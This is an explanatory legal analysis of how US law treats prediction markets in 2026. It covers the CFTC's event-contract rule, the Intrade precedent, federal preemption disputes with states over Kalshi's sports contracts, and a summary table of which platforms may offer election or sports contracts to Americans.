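The CFTC approved the final rule on 4 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the rule keeps the settlement test for "involve" and requires a public-interest review instead of an automatic ban. The 2011 wording remains in force until the rule takes effect, 60 days after its official publication.

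The CFTC's 2023 argument that election contracts involve unlawful activity fails under the settlement test, because a contract on who wins an election settles on a lawful vote. The agency could therefore subject such a contract to a public-interest review only by treating the election itself as gaming or a similar activity. Cobb rejected the gaming argument, and the CFTC abandoned it in June.

Some contracts connected with elections could still fall under the special rule, such as one that pays if somebody stuffs a ballot box, because that is a crime. A registered exchange must also avoid contracts that are easy to manipulate, whatever their subject, and the argument about manipulation now probably has its best chance under that requirement. For example, a few people could decide what a candidate says in a speech, but not which party controls the Senate.

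A later CFTC could rewrite Regulation 40.11 again, but it would struggle to return to its position in the Nadex order, because Cobb based her ruling on the statute, which the agency cannot change. It could instead try to add elections to the list as a "similar activity", a power it has never used, but it would have to explain what an election has in common with gaming, war or crime. Congress could add elections to the list by amending the statute.

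## Whether the Intrade ruling supports federal control over the states

By 2026 the CFTC and Kalshi were on the same side, and their main opponents were the states. Kalshi and Polymarket sell contracts on sports results, which many states regard as bets that their laws either forbid or reserve for licensed bookmakers. The platforms and the CFTC reply that the contracts are swaps traded on registered exchanges, and that Congress gave the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over such swaps. Kalshi's own advertising, quoted in Proskauer's *Hedge or Bet*, weakens this argument by promising "legal sports betting in all 50 states".

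To side with the platforms, a court normally has to accept first that a sports contract is a swap, and then that federal law preempts state gambling law for swaps on a registered exchange. The federal government has used the Intrade ruling only to support the first point.

### The citation in the Wisconsin case

Wisconsin brought enforcement actions against registered exchanges and the brokers that connect customers to them. On 9 June 2026 it asked a federal court to stop Kalshi, Coinbase and Robinhood from offering sports contracts in the state. A week later, the federal government filed the CFTC's *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) in its own suit against Wisconsin in another federal court. Page 14 of the reply cites Judge Lamberth's 2015 opinion.

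The government cited the Intrade ruling in a back-up argument. Its main claim was that a sports contract meets the part of the swap definition that covers payments depending on an event with a potential economic consequence. It then argued that the contract also meets a separate part of the definition, which covers options based on the value of a commodity. Wisconsin had objected that sports contracts are not options. The government answered that they are binary options, and quoted Lamberth's description of these as paying "nothing or a considerable amount depending on the satisfaction of some condition", which is how a contract on the winner of a game pays.

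The government cited the Intrade case for the meaning of "binary option", but not in its argument on preemption, which takes up about half the brief and relies on other decisions.

The government's brief also did not use Intrade to answer Wisconsin's major-questions argument, where the case would have fit more naturally. Under the major-questions doctrine, courts are suspicious of an agency that claims to find a sweeping new power in an old statute. The government replied that the CFTC had regulated event contracts as binary options and swaps for decades, and referred the court to the history in the agency's proposal of 12 June, which leaves out Intrade. The 2005 order and the 2012 lawsuit are decent evidence that the agency was policing event contracts long before Kalshi existed. But citing them would have had an obvious weakness, because the CFTC named no sports contracts in either case.

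### What the 2015 ruling can support

Lamberth's description fits a sports contract because it concerns how a contract pays, whatever its subject. An Intrade customer received $10 or nothing depending on the price of gold, and a Kalshi customer receives $1 or nothing depending on a football score. But the government also had to show that the option was based on a commodity, which does depend on the subject. Lamberth read "commodity" broadly enough to include the weather and US economic statistics, but he did not have to decide whether a game could be a commodity because the CFTC's 2012 complaint listed no sports contracts.

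To support that point, the government cited the statute, which defines one kind of commodity as an occurrence that the parties cannot control and that is "associated with a financial, commercial, or economic consequence". The government's main argument relies on nearly the same test. A judge who thinks that a football result lacks the right kind of economic consequence will probably reject both arguments, so citing the Intrade ruling would not help the government.

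The government quoted the statute as covering an "option of any kind", but the full phrase, which the CFTC printed in its June proposal, is "put, call, cap, floor, collar, or similar option of any kind". A put or a call is the right to sell or buy something at a set price, so a state could also argue that a bet on a game is not "similar" to one. The brief does not discuss this difficulty. Lamberth's ruling would give the government a partial answer, because he held that contracts paying all or nothing are options. However, he was applying the older ban on off-exchange commodity options, and he relied partly on deference to the CFTC. In the Wisconsin brief, the government urged the court to find the best reading of the statute independently, and cited the 2024 decision that ended such deference.

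Congress also changed the law in 2010, while Intrade was operating. It defined "swap", required swaps sold to the general public to trade on a registered exchange, and extended the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction to swaps traded there. The CFTC's charges against Intrade covered trading before and after the change, but the agency brought them under the options ban. Lamberth therefore did not rule on the provisions central to the present dispute.

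The biggest difference between the two cases is that Intrade was unregistered. To punish it, the CFTC had to show that federal law applied to its contracts. The federal government can stop Wisconsin only if it shows that state gambling law does not apply, which is a much stronger claim because federal and state law often cover the same conduct. Wisconsin cited *Wyeth v. Levine*, in which the Supreme Court let a patient sue a drug company under state law even though the federal regulator had approved the drug's label. No state was a party to the Intrade case. If one had prosecuted Intrade for illegal gambling, Lamberth's ruling would not have determined whether the court should dismiss the charge.

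Supporters of federal control could still draw a fairness argument from the case, though the government did not make it in Wisconsin. The CFTC told Intrade, and later Polymarket, that the lawful way to sell event contracts to Americans was through a registered exchange. If each state can ban the contracts anyway, registration gives an exchange much less than the agency implied. That is a reason for Congress to want a single national regulator, but a court still needs a statute that creates one.

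### The government's argument for preemption

The government relied on the words "exclusive jurisdiction". Wisconsin argued that the clause merely divides work among federal agencies, but the government pointed to the next sentence of the Act, which preserves the powers of other federal and state authorities "except as hereinabove provided". That exception would be pointless if the grant of exclusive jurisdiction took nothing away from the states. The federal appeals court for the Seventh Circuit, whose decisions bind trial courts in Wisconsin, has also twice held that the clause displaces state laws that would "directly affect trading on or the operation of a futures market".

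Wisconsin's best evidence was a different provision, in which Congress expressly displaced state gaming laws for contracts that the Act excludes or the CFTC exempts from its ordinary rules. The state inferred that gaming laws still apply to all other contracts, including those on registered exchanges. The government called the provision a backstop. Wisconsin's reading would apply state gambling law to contracts that the CFTC supervises closely but not to those it hardly supervises. Before 2010, most swaps between wealthy participants fell outside the Act's requirements, and state gambling law could not be applied to them. Wisconsin's reading would mean that Congress exposed swaps to state gambling law in the same statute that put them under federal supervision.

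This is a good answer for ordinary financial swaps. The government added that a state able to ban sports contracts could also ban interest-rate swaps. It cited a 1907 precedent in which Wisconsin's highest court described ordinary futures as "gambling contracts, and void". But a court can let states ban sports contracts without letting them ban interest-rate swaps, by holding that a sports contract is not a swap.

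The government also argued that an exchange could not obey both federal and state rules. A CFTC regulation requires registered exchanges to give customers impartial access, and a state ban would force them to turn people away because of where they live. The agency's November 2026 order against blocking users by state uses the same reasoning.

### The states' best answer

The most persuasive reply is that the swap definition must be read more narrowly than its wording allows. According to Manatt's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Casts Uncertainty Over Prediction Markets for Sports Event Contracts*, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit accepted that a broad reading of the definition could include sports contracts, but rejected that reading as too literal. Swaps have historically moved an existing risk from one party to another. For instance, a company with a variable-rate loan can use a swap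 to protect itself against rising interest rates, but a fan who buys a contract on a game usually had no money at risk before buying it.

The distinction isn't perfect. Speculators trade ordinary futures too, and some businesses do gain or lose money depending on how games turn out. In December 2020 a registered exchange called ErisX self-certified contracts on National Football League games. It meant them for licensed bookmakers with too much money bet on one side, and for stadium owners and vendors who lose business when the home team plays badly.

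The ErisX episode also helps the states somewhat, by making it harder for the CFTC to dismiss the comparison with gambling. The CFTC opened a review of whether the contracts involved gaming, and ErisX withdrew them one day before the deadline. A commissioner later said that the agency's staff had drafted an order banning them as gaming that was contrary to the public interest. But the agency was reviewing the contracts under the special rule, so it evidently thought it had authority over them.

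Blanche Lincoln, the senator who wrote the special rule, has been quoted in support of both sides. In 2010 she said that contracts on events such as the Super Bowl would be "used solely for gambling". In an April 2026 letter to the CFTC from her consulting firm, she gave the Super Bowl as an example of a sporting event with "strong commercial value".

A literal reading would also cover too much. A bet with a Las Vegas bookmaker and a contract on Kalshi depend on the same game, with the same consequences for sponsors and broadcasters. Wisconsin warned that if one is a swap, so is the other, and federal law would force all sports betting onto prediction markets. The government replied that a bookmaker bets against its customers, while an exchange only matches them with one another and charges a fee. The businesses do differ in this way, but the event part of the swap definition does not mention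 who takes the other side of a contract.

The Intrade case arguably helps the states here, although nothing in the Wisconsin brief indicates that the state raised it. Since 2010, the registration requirement that Intrade broke has also applied to swaps. If every sports bet were a swap, every licensed bookmaker would be breaking the same requirement. A court may reasonably doubt that Congress intended this result and then left the bookmakers alone for years.

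### Four appeals courts

The Third Circuit ruled first, siding with Kalshi against New Jersey by two votes to one on 6 April 2026. According to Porter (2026), *KalshiEX, LLC v. Flaherty*, the majority treated sports contracts as swaps because games have financial effects on sponsors, advertisers, television networks and local communities. It also defined the relevant field of law as trading on registered exchanges, which the federal government regulates, rather than gambling, which states have traditionally regulated. Law360's *Where the Preemption Fight Over Prediction Markets Stands* (2026) stresses that the ruling was preliminary. The court found that Kalshi had a reasonable chance of winning, left in place an order protecting it from New Jersey's gambling laws, and returned the case to the trial court.

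The Ninth Circuit unanimously ruled the other way on 28 August, holding that Kalshi had not shown that federal law probably displaces Nevada law. Katten's *Sports Bets or Swaps?* reports that Nevada could therefore resume enforcement.

The Sixth Circuit followed on 25 September with a 3–0 decision for Ohio and Tennessee. According to Tupikova's *Sixth Circuit Rules 3-0 That Ohio and Tennessee Can Enforce Gambling Law* (2026), the judges ruled that the contracts are not swaps, and that Kalshi would have to obey the states' gambling laws even if they were. The second holding does more to limit the use of the Intrade ruling, because Kalshi would still lose even if Lamberth's definition persuaded a judge in Ohio that a sports contract is an option, and so a swap.

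These rulings also weakened the government's position in Wisconsin, where in June it had relied on trial court decisions from Arizona and Tennessee. The appeals courts for those states, the Ninth and Sixth Circuits respectively, have since rejected Kalshi's arguments.

The law professor Steve Vladeck counted a 2–1 split against Kalshi in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (2026), written on 9 November. The split became 3–1 later that month, when the Fourth Circuit refused to protect Kalshi from Maryland's gambling laws. That panel divided 2–1, and the two judges in the majority gave different reasons, according to Tupikova's *Fourth Circuit Refuses Kalshi Injunction Against Maryland* (2026). Maryland clearly won, but the differing reasons make the decision weaker support for any particular theory of why the states should win.

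### New rules, criminal charges and the Supreme Court

The CFTC responded to its losses in court by trying to settle the definition of a swap itself. In October 2026 it published two rules, described in Tupikova's *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (2026). The first, which took effect on publication, excludes bets with licensed sportsbooks from the definition. This keeps a broad definition from making bookmakers unlawful swap dealers. The second, a proposal, would add event contracts to the definition. It covers contracts on sports, politics and culture, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*.

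Together the rules would draw the line between bookmakers and exchanges that the government had defended in Wisconsin. Judges may not accept it, because they no longer owe the CFTC deference and may be suspicious of an agency that redefines a term in the middle of a lawsuit. In the CFTC's favour, Congress did instruct it in 2010 to define "swap" further, jointly with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of stocks and bonds. Kalshi has already asked all the judges of the Sixth Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the October proposals "substantially undermine" the September ruling, according to Law360's *Kalshi Seeks Full 6th Circ. Review Of Sports Contract Ruling*.

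Utah has gone further than the states that threatened civil enforcement. In late October the CFTC sued to stop the state from applying its gambling laws to Kalshi. A day later Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two co-founders with felonies. The CFTC's lawsuit against Intrade, by contrast, was civil and named only companies.

New Jersey asked the Supreme Court on 2 September to review the Third Circuit's decision. The state had obtained extra time to file, hoping another appeals court would disagree with the Third Circuit, and the Ninth Circuit did so five days before the filing. Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia urged the Court to take the case, as did the National Football League and the Cabazon Band, a Native American tribe, according to Tupikova's *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court* (2026). By early November, the Court had three petitions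 from two of the appellate cases.

Yang reports in *Kalshi Asks Supreme Court to Delay Review of Prediction Markets Case* that Kalshi filed a brief on the Monday after the CFTC approved its rule of 4 December, arguing that the new rule justified a delay. Yang describes the rule as explicitly putting sports contracts under federal jurisdiction. That description fits the October proposal on swaps better than the rule that Newsroom America reported on 4 December, which rewrites Regulation 40.11 and so concerns which contracts the CFTC may bar. In writing such a rule, the CFTC assumes that it has jurisdiction over sports contracts, but the appeals courts that ruled against Kalshi have already rejected the company's claim to federal protection.

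### What each kind of platform may offer Americans

In December 2026 the position for real-money contracts was as follows.

| Platform | Election contracts | Sports contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Unregistered, based in the US | Not to the general public, unless the CFTC or its staff have made an exception | Not as event contracts; a licensed sportsbook may take bets where state law allows |
| Foreign and unregistered | Not to Americans | Not to Americans |
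| Registered exchange | Yes under federal law; no appeals court has decided whether states can object | Yes according to the CFTC, but several states may enforce their gambling laws |

The exceptions for unregistered platforms are narrow. PredictIt's no-action letter covers political questions and economic indicators but excludes war, terrorism and assassination. Neither that letter nor the one for the Iowa Electronic Markets covers sports.

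Being based abroad does not exempt a platform from US law when it serves American customers, as Dublin-based Intrade found. A foreign platform that wants those customers can open a separate business on a registered exchange, as Polymarket did.

Registered exchanges face different risks from sports contracts than from election contracts. The CFTC's June proposal treated sports, but not elections, as gaming, so the agency could ban a sports contract that was against the public interest. The proposal listed factors for and against gaming contracts, and suggested that contracts on games of pure chance would usually fail the public interest test.

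The four appellate rulings were about sports contracts. The argument that an election contract is a swap is also stronger, even on the Ninth Circuit's narrower view, because a change of government can alter taxes, tariffs and subsidies that businesses already depend on. But many states prohibit betting on elections, and they could use the Sixth Circuit's second holding against Kalshi. Under that holding, commodities law would not protect a sports contract even if it were a swap, and a state could argue that the same applies to an election contract. The Sixth Circuit has not adopted that argument.

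Whether a registered exchange can sell sports contracts depends on the state. In New Jersey, the Third Circuit's ruling protects Kalshi from state gambling law while the case continues. Appeals courts have refused Kalshi that protection in Nevada, Ohio, Tennessee and Maryland. An exchange that keeps selling in those four states risks state enforcement, and one that blocks their residents risks breaching the CFTC's November order. It could avoid both risks by withdrawing its sports contracts nationwide, but it would lose most of its business.
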